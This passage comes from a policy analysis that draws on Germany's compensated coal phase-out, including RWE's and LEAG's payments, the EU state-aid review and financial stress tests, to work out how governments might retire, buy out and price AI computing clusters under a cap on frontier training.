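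Germany ended up with a high carbon price anyway. An EU carbon allowance cost about €15 when the Coal Commission first met in 2018 and more than €80 by early 2022. In September 2026 the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced that enough plants had left the market to put Germany below its capacity limit for 2029, so it would order no closures that year (*Coal phaseout*, 2026). Hauke Hermann of the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, told Clean Energy Wire that he expects market forces to end coal power by 2031 or 2032 (*Germany's coal exit quietly progressing, likely completed by 2032*). Germany probably paid for some closures that the carbon price would soon have caused, but in 2020 nobody could be sure the price would rise so far.

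A tax on training would be a poor way to enforce a limit. At the H100 speed used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations, 100 times the MIRI ceiling, would take about 28 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $70 million. A tax that doubled that cost would hardly discourage a developer expecting to earn $8 billion from the model, as in the earlier example of a rush before a ban. The tax would have to be more than 100 times the rent to make the run unprofitable.

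The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when regulators are unsure what compliance will cost, limiting quantity works better than setting a price if harm rises steeply beyond some point. People who fear that a single large run could be disastrous believe this applies to frontier training. A tax would still let the richest developer carry out that run.

### Buying plants out in Asia

The Asian Development Bank (ADB), which is owned by governments, tried to retire coal plants early by refinancing them. The World Bank's *To Phase Down* (2024) describes the ADB's first pilot, a deal to close Cirebon-1, a private plant in Indonesia, in 2035 instead of 2042. To attract private lenders, the ADB would lend at below-market rates and take the first losses.

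A fund that accepts a lower return than a plant's owner can buy the plant at a fair price and close it early. Suppose a plant will earn $100 million a year for 18 years. To an owner that needs a 10% return, this income is worth about $820 million today. A fund that needs only 5% could pay that price, recover it with interest in 11 years, and close the plant seven years early.

By July 2024 the Cirebon-1 deal was still a plan, and the World Bank judged that progress under this and similar programmes had "largely stalled". Coal plants in developing Asia were only about 15 years old on average, demand for electricity was growing fast, and governments had little money to cover the losses. Many plants also had long contracts with state utilities, some of them take-or-pay. A government that closed such a plant could face termination fees and lawsuits. Data centres have similar contracts, so buying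 the building would not be enough to close one.

The financing method also works badly for chips because they earn their money so quickly. If a cluster will earn $100 million a year for four years, that income is worth about $317 million today at a 10% discount rate. A fund that bought the cluster at that price and needed a 5% return would have to run it for about three and a half years to recover its money, so the cheaper financing would bring closure forward by less than six months. The method would have more effect on buildings and power connections, which last for decades. The World Bank suggests reusing old coal sites for data centres because the sites already have high-voltage connections.

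### Selling the chips to the joint project

If a joint project did all the frontier training, owners outside it could sell or lease their chips to it, an option coal owners never had. In the opening example, the chips were worth $500 million for other work. If they were worth $700 million to the project, any price in between would leave both sides better off. But the project would have no rival bidder, so it could buy the chips for little more than $500 million unless the governments behind it set a fairer price.

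The project could also lease a whole site and leave the chips where they are. The site's lenders would then rely on a government-backed tenant, which is safer than most AI developers, and inspectors would know where the chips were.

However, the project could use only some of the capacity. In the earlier count, 40 units did frontier training and the treaty allowed 10 units to continue. Even if the project did all the permitted training and bought every chip it needed, it would buy only 10 units, and the owners of the other 30 would need another use for them. If it bought all 40 to satisfy their owners, it could train as much as the whole industry had before. Its founding agreement should therefore limit how many chips it may operate and, once it reaches that limit, require it to give up an old chip for each new one. Owners in countries outside the project might not be able to sell to it.

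### Whether owners should be paid

A government might pay owners because the law protects their property, because payment buys their consent, or because a willing owner closes sooner. The German coal exit supports all three reasons. Germany's earlier nuclear exit had led to lawsuits and settlements of over €2.4 billion, and the Coal Commission wanted to avoid a repeat. Owners who won in the first auction had to stop selling new coal power a month later and stop supplying any within seven months of winning. The Dutch ban, by contrast, allowed newer plants to burn coal until 2030.

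On the other hand, owners had plenty of warning. The EU had put a price on carbon in 2005, yet RWE opened its Westfalen plant in 2014 and the Swedish utility Vattenfall opened Moorburg in 2015. Both received payments to close them in 2020, whereas a company that had cancelled a similar plant over climate concerns got nothing. If investors expect similar payments under an AI limit, they have less reason to hesitate before building another data centre. A cut-off date would deal with purchases made after the announcement, but not with earlier ones made in the hope of compensation.

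Under American law, restricting the use of chips may cost the government less than taking them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court wrote that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make it worthless. The remark mainly concerned goods for sale, so it may not fully apply to chips that a company uses itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case raisins. The government might therefore be able to ban training without paying chip owners, but it would probably have to pay them if it moved their chips into a government warehouse.

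The strongest reason to pay AI owners is that owners who expect no compensation have an incentive to hide their chips or send them abroad before the ban starts. A coal plant cannot be hidden, so a government can close it even if the owner objects. A sensible compromise would be to pay AI owners for actions that make the limit enforceable, such as registering their chips, admitting inspectors, and selling or destroying hardware on request, but to pay little or nothing for lost training income. Companies that built data centres with official encouragement would have good reason to call this unfair, and a government might have to pay them more to avoid years in court.

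The German auctions also suggest that governments should reduce the compensation they offer for closing over time, then order any remaining capacity to close without compensation. The schedule for chips would need to be much shorter than the three years Germany allowed, perhaps a few months, because chips lose value so fast.

### Reopening in an emergency

Germany brought closed coal capacity back in 2022, after Russia cut off most of its gas deliveries. More than a dozen fossil-fuel plants returned to the market from the grid reserve, which keeps plants on standby and normally bars them from selling electricity. RWE also kept two lignite units running past their closing date, as part of the deal that brought its coal exit forward to 2030. The emergency rules expired in March 2024. Auctions for new closures continued throughout, as Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues coal exit auctions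 amid energy crisis* reported at the time.

The German government may soon use the reserve again, because the war with Iran has made gas scarce. Under a draft law, coal and oil plants in the reserve, and others due to close in 2026 or 2027, would have to stock enough fuel to replace gas plants. They could run only if the government formally declared a gas shortage. The law would expire on 31 March 2028, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany plans to ready coal and oil power plants for gas emergency* (2026).

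The government has also considered using reserve plants just to lower electricity prices, which shows how easily an emergency reserve can become a way to save money. Clean Energy Wire's *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed* (2026) reports that consultants estimated this could cut wholesale prices by up to 5% in 2027 but raise the power sector's emissions by up to 10%. The economy ministry thought the EU was unlikely to allow it.

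Hermann thinks this flexibility has helped the coal agreement survive, and the 2022 exceptions ended on schedule. The draft law also leaves out plants that have shut down completely, because restarting one would take 12 to 24 months on average, according to iDNES.cz's *Německo chce v případě nouze opět zapojit uhelné elektrárny, zní z médií*.

If an owner only switches a cluster off, it could be training again within days. The most likely reason to restart it would be fear that another country was secretly training a more powerful model, which is when the limit would matter most. Contracts should therefore make restarting slow. The owner could remove the fast network equipment that connects the chips, and inspectors could store it under seal in another country. The chips could still do inference in an emergency.

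The contract should also specify which emergencies allow frontier training to resume, who must agree, and when the exception ends. For each month the cluster is used for frontier training again, the owner should repay part of its compensation. Repayment would not deter a government that orders the restart itself, so the treaty should also require the other countries' consent.

### Emissions and training that move elsewhere

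Closing a German coal plant does not automatically reduce Europe's emissions, because another company can buy the plant's unused emissions allowances and emit the same amount. Germany's coal law therefore provides for cancelling allowances to match the extra reduction caused by the closures.

Suppose a closed plant used to emit 3 million tonnes a year, and the gas plants that replace its electricity emit 1 million. The closure frees 2 million allowances. If the EU's reserve for surplus allowances removes 500,000 of them from the market, Germany needs to cancel the other 1.5 million.

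Training could move in a similar way. A developer whose cluster closes might rent chips from a cloud company or finish the training run abroad. The closure contract should therefore cover the developer's subsidiaries and any computing it rents, wherever the chips are, although this would still not stop a rival from expanding.

The closest equivalent to cancelling allowances would be cutting chip production, which the governing council in the MIRI draft could cap. If owners retire chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s and factories then replace them, the world has as much computing capacity as before, and the new chips are probably more efficient. The council could prevent this by lowering the cap by the amount retired. Without such a cap, a government that buys chips to retire them may mostly be paying for its industry to upgrade.

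### Resale abroad

Even heavy coal equipment can be moved to another country. The Kaiserstuhl coking plant in Dortmund, which turned coal into fuel for steelmaking, closed in 2000 after only eight years. A Chinese company bought it, took it apart and rebuilt it in Shandong. The plant closed for commercial reasons, but if a climate policy had closed it, the emissions would have moved with the equipment.

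Chips are far easier to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips in their servers weigh around 1,600 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in about a dozen trips. Smugglers have already taken Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls. A limit could make smuggling worse, because owners might sell idle chips cheaply to anyone who would take them.

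Contracts like those in Germany's coal auctions would not stop retired chips from being used elsewhere. The winning owners promised only to stop burning coal at a particular plant, and they could convert it to gas or biomass. A contract for chips has to apply to the hardware wherever it goes. The owner should register every chip by serial number when it signs, sell only to buyers that inspectors can monitor, and hold those buyers to the same conditions. The government should also have the right to match any buyer's offer.

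Part of the payment should depend on the chips still being there at the end. Suppose a chip would fetch $20,000 on the black market and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing it is missing. If caught, the owner would have to lose more than $80,000 per missing chip for selling to be unprofitable on average. That is several times what the chip is worth, so withholding the payment for that chip would not be enough. The contract would need a separate penalty, and the owner would have to provide a bank guarantee in case it went bankrupt before paying.

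## Setting the compensation

Whatever method a government uses to close capacity, it has to decide how much to pay. Germany promised RWE €2.6 billion for closing its lignite plants early, then needed three years to convince the European Commission that the sum was not too high. RWE put its losses from the closures at €8.7 billion, while Greenpeace argued that the company should get €154 million at most. Much of the gap comes from different estimates of what the plants would have earned if RWE had kept them open. Nobody can check such estimates afterwards, and estimates for AI chips would be harder to agree on than RWE's.

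### The first calculation: profits to 2061

Germany had to show that it was not paying RWE more than the closures would cost the company. The main cost was forgone profits. To estimate them, consultants simulated the electricity market hour by hour, assuming that each plant would run whenever running made money. They added up what each plant would have earned after its legal closing date, discounted to present value at 7.5% a year.

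The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), the letter that opened the investigation, puts RWE's forgone profits at €1.525 billion and the value of its €2.6 billion compensation at €1.337 billion. The compensation was worth so much less than its full amount because Germany planned to pay it in 15 equal instalments, the last in 2034.

The result depended on some plants running for a very long time. The model assumed that RWE's plants would run for 48 to 70 years in total. In 2023 the Commission in one place described these as additional years, evidently by mistake, since the model stopped in 2061. Four units due to close after 2030 accounted for €885 million of the forgone profits. Without them, RWE's forgone profits were €640 million, less than half the value of the compensation.

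Germany's evidence was also inconsistent. The European Commission noted that RWE's plants would have to run until 2051 before their forgone profits exceeded the compensation. But a study of mining costs that Germany had submitted gave lignite plants lives of only 40 to 55 years, so the last of them would have closed by 2051. With those shorter lives, RWE's forgone profits would at best have roughly equalled its compensation.

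The carbon price was an even bigger problem. The model's long-term prices came from a 2018 forecast by the International Energy Agency, which put carbon dioxide at $25 a tonne in 2025 and $43 in 2040. The European price averaged €53 in 2021, already above the forecast for 2040. A lignite plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide for every megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, so each extra €10 on the carbon price cuts its profit by about €10 per MWh.

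The European Commission doubted that such old plants could keep running without expensive upgrades, and asked whether a 7.5% discount rate was high enough for the risk in such distant forecasts. Germany had supplied separate figures for only two units and had not tested how much the result would change if electricity or carbon prices turned out differently.

### The revised calculation: three years at market prices

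In December 2022 Germany submitted a much simpler calculation. It covered the nine units that had closed or would close by 31 March 2025 and left out the seven that would close later. For each unit covered, it counted profits for at most three years after closure.

The consultants replaced the long-term forecast with futures prices, which traders agree in advance for electricity to be delivered later. For each unit that had already closed, they averaged prices from the two weeks before it closed. For the others, they used prices from 21 October to 4 November 2022. They took carbon prices from the same periods.

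They took the income at those prices and subtracted the cost of carbon, mining and running the plant. They also lowered the electricity price by 1.7% in 2023 and 3.2% in 2026, because electricity would have been cheaper if the plants had stayed open. RWE's remaining plants gain from the higher actual price, and the calculation does not seem to deduct that gain.

The table applies the same mining costs to an illustrative plant that turns 40% of the energy in its lignite into electricity. It uses each year's average market prices rather than futures prices and leaves out the plant's own fixed costs. All figures are in euros per MWh of electricity.

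| Year | Electricity price | Carbon cost | Mining cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 25 | 16 | −10 |
| 2021 | 97 | 53 | 16 | 28 |
| 2022 | 235 | 81 | 16 | 139 |

A lignite plant that was losing money in 2020 could therefore make a large profit two years later, so the closing date mattered a great deal. Germany claimed no forgone profits for Niederaußem D, which closed in December 2020, but did claim them for the units that closed a year later, when traders expected much higher prices.

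Germany's first calculation included only the mining costs that vary with output. The new one also included the mines' fixed costs, which are about three times as large, and this reduced the estimate of RWE's loss. For the plant in the table, the change lowers the profit on each MWh by about €12. A mine that still supplies other plants keeps most of its fixed costs when one plant closes, so RWE's real loss was probably larger than the estimate.

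The new estimate of forgone profits was €2.2 billion in present value, compared with compensation worth €1.7 billion. The estimate had risen by almost half because electricity had become so expensive, even though Germany had cut the period from decades to three years, dropped the most distant profits and counted more costs.

### What the Commission accepted

EU guidelines require this kind of compensation to be the minimum necessary. The European Commission compared RWE's expected profits with and without the closures. It excluded 2026 because traders in Germany can usually fix electricity prices about three years ahead, so contracts signed in late 2022 could plausibly have covered deliveries only up to the end of 2025. This reduced the estimate of forgone profits by €131 million to €2.0 billion, which was still more than the compensation.

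The guidelines also normally require a government to update its calculation if a plant closes more than three years after the award. The Commission did not require this for RWE, because every unit in the calculation would close within that time. It accepted the payment in December 2023 without examining the extra costs of restoring the mines, because the forgone profits alone justified the whole sum.

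This result depends on discounting, although Germany argued that a higher or lower discount rate would not change it. Before discounting, RWE receives €2.6 billion for about €2.3 billion of forgone profits. The compensation is worth less than the profits only because the profits would have come by 2026, while the instalments run until the end of 2029.

Discounted at 7.5%, the instalments are worth roughly €2 billion at the end of 2022, about the same as the profits the Commission accepted. Germany's figure of €1.7 billion seems to deduct inflation as well, which is reasonable if Germany also deducted inflation from the profits.

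But Germany left out some income that RWE had lost. It ignored what the plants earned from selling heat and helping to balance the grid. It also assumed that a cap on electricity companies' revenue would last until April 2024, although the cap ended in June 2023. Correcting this would have added €181 million for one plant. These omissions probably outweigh the doubt about inflation.

### Why closing in 2030 cost no more than closing in 2038

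The 2022 deal moved the closure of RWE's three newest coal units, Niederaußem K and Neurath F and G (about 3 gigawatts in total), from the end of 2038 to March 2030. RWE's compensation stayed at €2.6 billion. Germany told the European Commission that RWE would make up for the lost years partly by running two older units, Neurath D and E, for 15 months longer than planned.

Those months came at a very profitable time. Neurath D and E have a combined capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, so if they ran three-quarters of the time, they would generate about 10 million MWh over those months. At an illustrative profit of €50 per MWh, RWE would earn €500 million. At a 7.5% discount rate, €500 million in 2023 is equivalent to €1.1 billion in 2034.

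RWE also gave up less than the change of dates suggests. The 2021 contract already let Germany bring the 2038 closures forward to 2035 without paying more. The new agreement kept the total compensation the same but replaced the 15 equal instalments with four of €173 million and six of €318 million, ending in 2029. At a 7.5% discount rate, receiving the money sooner is worth about €200 million to RWE, so the earlier closure did cost the government something.

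The deal makes the first calculation look even weaker. Germany had put a value of €885 million on the profits that these three units and a fourth would make after their original closing dates, mostly after 2038. On the same forecast, the eight years before 2038 should also have been worth a lot. Yet RWE gave them up for no increase in total compensation, presumably because it expected high carbon prices to remove much of the profit by then.

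The German government had until 15 August 2026 to decide whether to put the three units into a reserve until the end of 2033, and it is unclear whether it has used this option. Germany told the Commission that a reserve would be a new measure with its own terms, so any payment for keeping the units on standby would probably come on top of the compensation for closing them. A contract to retire an AI cluster should set the price of standby at the start, because the owner can ask for more once the government needs the cluster again.

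### Old power plants and new chips

RWE would have written off the full cost of 14 of its 16 units by the time they closed. Thirteen of them opened between 1962 and 1976, and a study for Germany's environment ministry put the average write-off period for a lignite plant at around 25 years. The fourteenth, Niederaußem K, opened in 2003 and will be about 27 years old in 2030. The other two, Neurath F and G, opened in 2012 and would still have had a combined book value of about €570 million.

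Compensation for lost book value would therefore have gone entirely to Neurath F and G. But book value doesn't show what a plant can still earn, and all €2.0 billion of the compensation for forgone profits was for eight older units that RWE had written off.

The age of the plants did matter to whether RWE was legally entitled to compensation. The European Commission concluded that German law would have allowed the closures without it. The Commission cited a 2009 case about a poultry farm whose owner had expected its investment to pay off over 15 to 20 years. Stricter welfare rules for laying hens arrived sooner, and the court held that owners have no right to be protected from new laws for as long as it takes to recover their costs. If a German court did award RWE compensation, the Commission expected it to cover only Neurath F and G.

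Owners of AI chips would have a better claim than RWE to money they had not yet recovered, because most of their chips are new. In the opening example, the chips still had a book value of $720 million when the law changed. The better claim would not extend to any value the chips had already lost to newer ones.

A government should also avoid paying both book value and forgone profits for the same chips. The owner expected to recover the purchase price out of those profits, so paying both would cover part of the loss twice.

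### Whether Germany overpaid

The estimates below show how much the choice of method matters, though they are not all in the same year's money and cover different losses.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace | The most that RWE should receive | 0.154 |
| Book value in 2030 | Unrecovered cost of Neurath F and G | 0.57 |
| Germany, first calculation | Profits up to 2061 | 1.5 |
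| European Commission | Profits of eight units up to 2025 | 2.0 |
| Germany, revised calculation | Profits of eight units up to 2026 | 2.2 |
| RWE | Profits of 5.5 and extra costs of 3.2 | 8.7 |

Greenpeace objected that Germany's first calculation used arbitrary electricity and carbon prices and ignored fixed costs that RWE would save by closing. It also argued for counting three years of lost profits instead of four or five. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, made similar points. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, estimated that carbon allowances would cost RWE €19.5 billion by 2039 and make profit impossible.

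The revised calculation addressed most of these objections. Germany switched to market prices, adopted the three-year limit and deducted all the fixed costs of mining, although Greenpeace had claimed that closure would save only about a fifth of them. The higher electricity prices more than offset these changes. The cost of carbon in 2039 no longer mattered, because the calculation ended in 2026.

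Eight local energy companies then objected to the European Commission that Germany was using prices caused by Russia's war in Ukraine to justify a promise made under completely different conditions. This is true of some units, but three had closed in December 2021, before the invasion, when prices were already high. RWE would have received those prices if it had kept the plants open, so its loss was real even though nobody had predicted it in 2020.

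Green Planet Energy, an energy supplier, argued that Germany's revision of its calculation within two years showed how fragile such estimates were. It wanted the payment to be adjusted as conditions changed. RWE replied that this would remove the certainty the contract was meant to provide. It also argued that overpayment was impossible because the compensation was so far below its losses. But that argument relies on RWE's own 2019 estimate of its losses, which used a discount rate of only 3.5%. A rate that low makes distant profits look much more valuable.

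Germany also said it had bought more than the closures. RWE gave up its right to sue in German courts or go to international arbitration, and accepted extra safeguards for the cost of restoring its mines. These concessions have some value, though less if the Commission is right that RWE would probably have lost in court.

The critics had the better case on the evidence available in 2020. Lignite was losing money, the carbon price was about to rise, and Germany could justify the sum only by counting profits from the distant future. But by the end of 2022, the closures had cost RWE at least as much as Germany was paying. The Commission tested whether the payment exceeded RWE's loss, and passing that test doesn't prove that RWE would have refused a smaller sum.

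The sum also passed partly by luck. Germany wrote €2.6 billion into law in 2020, before it had a convincing calculation, and an energy crisis later made one possible. If electricity had stayed as cheap as it was in 2020, the same three-year method might have shown no forgone profits. A government closing AI clusters should publish its method before it agrees on a sum.

### A formula for LEAG

LEAG, whose plants are in eastern Germany, got a different arrangement. The Commission approved up to €1.75 billion for it in November 2025, nearly two years after RWE's payment. LEAG's plants will close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, too far ahead for futures prices to be much help in setting the compensation.

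Another weakness of the first calculation for LEAG was its assumption that the company would extend its mines into two areas for which it lacked the required approvals. According to the European Commission, the calculation put forgone profits at €1.291 billion and the compensation at €565 million. Under an older plan by Vattenfall, the previous owner, forgone profits were only €371 million, less than the compensation.

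Germany then split the payment into two parts. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the first part, about €1.2 billion, covers LEAG's fixed extra costs of closing early. These include payments to workers who retire early or move to lower-paid jobs, extra costs after mining ends, and lost interest on savings. The other part, up to €550 million, is for forgone profits, which Germany will calculate with an approved formula when each plant closes.

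LEAG had argued against updating the calculation later, telling the European Commission that market expectations always change and that contracts exist to settle who bears that risk. That fairly describes RWE's deal, in which Germany would have overpaid if prices had fallen and RWE lost out when they rose. Because of the crisis, an uncapped formula would have cost Germany more than the fixed sum did.

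LEAG's formula caps compensation for lost profits at €550 million, which limits the government's risk. With the margins in the table above, a plant generating 5 million MWh a year would lose nothing by closing at 2020 prices, but almost €700 million in a single year at 2022 prices. LEAG therefore bears the risk that it will get nothing for lost profits, or that its losses will exceed the cap. In return, it has a firm claim to the larger sum for its costs.

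A fixed sum is more useful than an uncertain one to a company with debts. Once the Commission had approved the payment, RWE could show a lender exactly what it would receive and when. LEAG cannot do that for the compensation for its forgone profits, and a lender would probably value that part at well below €550 million. This difference would matter even more to an owner that had borrowed heavily to buy an AI cluster.

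### Pricing an AI cluster

A government that chose to cover lost training income could follow the same steps. Suppose a company owns a cluster of chips with three years of useful life left. Without a limit, the cluster would earn profits from frontier training of $3 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $1 billion in the third, as the best-paid work moved to newer chips. At a 7.5% discount rate, these profits are worth $2.8 billion, $1.7 billion and $0.8 billion today, or $5.3 billion in total.

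Stopping the training costs another $0.5 billion for work such as cancelling supply contracts and rebuilding the network. But the company can use the chips for inference, which will earn it $3.5 billion in today's money over the same three years. The table shows what the government would owe at two discount rates, in billions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Step | At 7.5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
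| Forgone training profits | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Add closure costs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract inference profits | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Compensation | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The higher rate lowers the value of the training profits by only 16%, but it reduces the compensation by more than a third because the other two figures stay the same. Applying the higher rate only to the training profits is fair if the inference income is much safer, perhaps because customers have already signed contracts. If both are equally risky, the government should discount both at 20%, which would make the compensation about $2.0 billion.

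The owner would argue for a low discount rate and the government for a high one. RWE's 3.5% and Germany's 7.5% both apply to an electricity company with an established market. Investors in AI usually expect much higher returns because they might lose everything. An owner that promises them 20% can't reasonably value the same profits at 7.5% when it claims compensation.

Estimating the costs takes as much care as choosing the discount rate. Forgone profit is the lost income minus the costs that the owner no longer has to pay. If the cluster uses less electricity after training stops, the saving reduces the loss. But the calculation should not deduct rent the company still owes on the building or the money it has already spent on chips.

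The government also has to avoid paying for the same profit twice. RWE owned both its power plants and its mines, so Germany could treat them as one business. In AI, a cloud company may own the chips while a developer rents them to train a model, and each could claim the whole profit from the training. If the developer still has to pay rent under its lease, the cloud company has lost nothing yet and should not be compensated for that rent. The government therefore needs to see the contracts before it accepts either claim.

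### When profits are growing fast

The example assumes everyone agrees on what the cluster would have earned, which would be the hardest part to settle in practice. Suppose a developer made a $1 billion profit last year. The table shows three possible futures and their value at 7.5%, in billions of dollars.

| Profits each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
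| Stay the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Double | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11.8 |

The highest value is about 15 times the lowest, even though the calculation covers only three years. Raising the discount rate to 20% would reduce the highest value to $9.1 billion, so the growth rate matters far more. A developer whose profits had doubled two years in a row would insist on the last row, the government would say that competition was about to end the boom, and both could believe what they said.

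The government could reduce the disagreement by paying only for what the existing chips would have earned. A fast-growing company may double its revenue by buying twice as many chips, but a cluster already running at full capacity cannot grow, just as a power plant cannot. A company that has not yet bought next year's chips loses their income but can also avoid their cost. Only higher prices or better use of the existing chips would then justify assuming higher profits.

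That rule would disadvantage a developer that is losing money now but expects to make large profits in five years. On a three-year calculation, closure might even appear to save it money. Its investors would call this absurd, because they invested in expectation of the later profits. But the developer would need new chips and better models to earn those profits, and RWE's case shows how unreliable such distant forecasts are.

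Prices for lignite power weren't stable either, since average electricity prices rose almost eightfold in two years. But RWE could have sold its output in advance at any time at a public price. No market for AI computing seems to be nearly as deep. Even a reliable price for renting a chip wouldn't show what a developer would have earned from the model it trained, because those earnings also depend on the model's quality and what rivals released.

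A formula applied at closure, like LEAG's, would not solve this problem. Germany can look up the price of electricity in 2038 because other companies will still be selling it, but once governments ban frontier training, nobody can look up what a new frontier model would have earned. The government would therefore have to base the training side of the calculation on prices from just before the announcement, or from earlier if rumours of a limit had already lowered them.

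Basing compensation on past profits is a poor alternative. Germany does this for certain lignite units that stop selling electricity and go on standby before they close, using their results from the previous three years. Under that method, an AI company with profits of $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion in successive years would get $2.3 billion a year. This is well below its latest profit, but too much if the boom was about to end.

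The government could still update the inference side later, because inference would remain legal and have a market price. But if it deducted each owner's actual profit from their compensation, owners would have no reason to look for customers. It would be better to deduct the market rent for the same type of chip, after normal running costs, and let owners keep anything they earned above that.

Compensation for developers would need a separate deduction for any gain from the limit itself. In the earlier example of a rush before a ban, a finished model earned up to $36 billion instead of $8 billion because no better model replaced it. Such a developer might lose its training income and still be much better off than without the limit, and the government should then pay it nothing for forgone profits. Cloud companies that only rent out chips would not share this gain, so paying both groups the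 same rate per chip would overpay the developers, underpay the cloud companies, or do both.

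## Protecting lenders, electricity customers and host regions

Compensation goes to the owners of AI capacity. A government could calculate it perfectly and still leave a bank short of capital, a household paying for a power line that no data centre uses, or a county without its biggest taxpayer. Regulators have different tools for protecting each of these groups, and the tools can conflict, because what an idle data centre owes its electricity company reduces what it can pay its lenders.

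### Finding out who has lent

Banks find it hard to work out how much they have lent against AI. The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure* reported in February 2026 that the ECB was asking individual lenders for details of their data-centre loans. A banker at one firm called the work complex because the firm was also counting indirect links, such as loans to the data centres' electricity suppliers. By November the ECB had estimated that data centres accounted for 1.2% to 1.3% of euro-zone banks' corporate exposures, according to Canepa and Koranyi's *Euro zone banks’ data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says*.

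A list of loans would still not show who bears the risk. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* describes how some large American banks have reached their internal limits on lending to data centres and are looking for ways to pass the risk on. One way is to keep the loan and pay an insurer or credit fund to cover part of any loss, which exposes the insurer or fund to a data centre it never lent to.

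Supervisors should ask banks what the terms of the leases and guarantees are, who the tenant behind each loan is, and who has bought part of the risk. Banks could collect most of this from contracts they already hold.

### What a climate stress test found

In 2024 European supervisors published a stress test on Fit for 55, the EU's package of laws for cutting emissions by 55% by 2030. According to the ECB's *Transition risk losses alone unlikely to threaten EU financial stability* (2024), it covered 110 banks, 2,331 insurers, 629 pension institutions and about 22,000 investment funds from 2022 to 2030.

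The supervisors assumed in every scenario that the laws took effect as planned. In the baseline, the economy grew roughly as central banks expected. The second scenario added a run, in which investors sell their holdings in carbon-intensive companies, and the third combined the run with a wider economic shock. The table gives losses as a percentage of the assets tested. "Direct" losses are on an institution's own holdings, and "total" losses also include the effects of stress spreading between institutions.

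| Sector | Run, direct | Run, total | Run and economic shock, direct | Run and economic shock, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 6.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Insurers | 5.2 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 23.3 |
| Investment funds | 6.1 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 25.0 |
| Whole system | 6.0 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 20.7 |

Total losses in the baseline were 5.3%. The run added 3.4 percentage points, and the economic shock added another 12. Investment Executive reports losses of €945 billion in the baseline, €1.5 trillion with the run, and €3.9 trillion with both the run and the economic shock. The supervisors concluded that the transition alone was unlikely to threaten financial stability, but that a transition during a downturn might cause disruption.

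The stress spread mostly through funds, adding 9.2 points to their losses in the worst scenario and 0.1 points to banks' losses. Higher capital requirements for banks would do little to limit this spread. However, a fund that loses a quarter of its value does not default, because its investors bear the loss.

The figures overstate the damage in one respect. ESMA's *One off Fit for 55 Climate Scenario Analysis Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the test looked only at assets and ignored income, such as the interest a bank continues to earn, which could offset part of the losses. But the result is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because investors had known about Fit for 55 for years. The Bank of England's *climate biennial exploratory scenario slides* report that in a British exercise from 2022, every participating bank and insurer lost less when governments acted early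 than when they acted late. A ban on frontier training that took effect the day it was announced would be closer to late action.

### Testing a ban on frontier training

Financial supervisors have begun to test the effects of trouble in the AI industry, but not of a legal limit on AI computing. The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was running simulations of AI risks, after a committee accused it of waiting to see what happened (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Singapore's central bank has published results from a test in which listed companies' revenue fell by up to 30% and interest rates rose by up to four percentage points, depending on each company's exposure to AI. About 32% of the companies, with 16% of corporate debt, could not cover their interest or would run short of cash within six months under those conditions,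 according to The Business Times' *One-third of Singapore-listed firms at risk in severe AI downturn*.

A test of a training limit could follow the four steps in the NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025): set the objective, choose the scenarios, estimate the losses, and publish and use the results. The objective would be to find out whether lenders could absorb an immediate ban. Eight years is too long for chips, so the test should cover two or three years and examine the first few weeks closely, when indebted funds might have to sell.

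Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has $20 billion of capital and $6 billion of data-centre loans. Of the loans, $3 billion depends on a hyperscaler that must keep paying rent, $2 billion is for buildings whose tenants may leave if the law changes, and $1 billion is for a company that rents out chips. The supervisor assumes a loss rate for each group.

| Scenario | Hyperscaler must pay | Tenant may leave | Chip rental company | Bank's loss | Share of capital |
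|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit announced early, inference allowed | 0% | 10% | 20% | $0.4 billion | 2% |
| Immediate ban, inference allowed | 0% | 25% | 50% | $1.0 billion | 5% |
| Immediate ban, inference restricted, shares fall | 5% | 50% | 80% | $1.95 billion | 10% |

The bank survives every scenario. But if it had lent all $6 billion to the chip rental company, it would lose $4.8 billion in the last scenario, nearly a quarter of its capital. Supervisors could use such a result to limit how much a bank lends to such companies.

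They would also have to test how funds and insurers react. The Bank of England is attempting this for private markets by giving banks and other investors a shock scenario and asking what they would do, according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). A similar exercise for AI might reveal that several funds plan to sell the same shares first.

Publishing a test of a ban could alarm investors who took it as a sign that one was coming. Running the test alongside other AI scenarios, such as those the Fed is already modelling, would make investors less likely to interpret it that way.

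### Capital that banks can use

A stress test offers protection only if supervisors act on the results, and the European authorities said theirs was not meant to set capital requirements. Supervisors usually act by making banks build up a buffer of extra capital in good times, which they can let the banks use in bad times.

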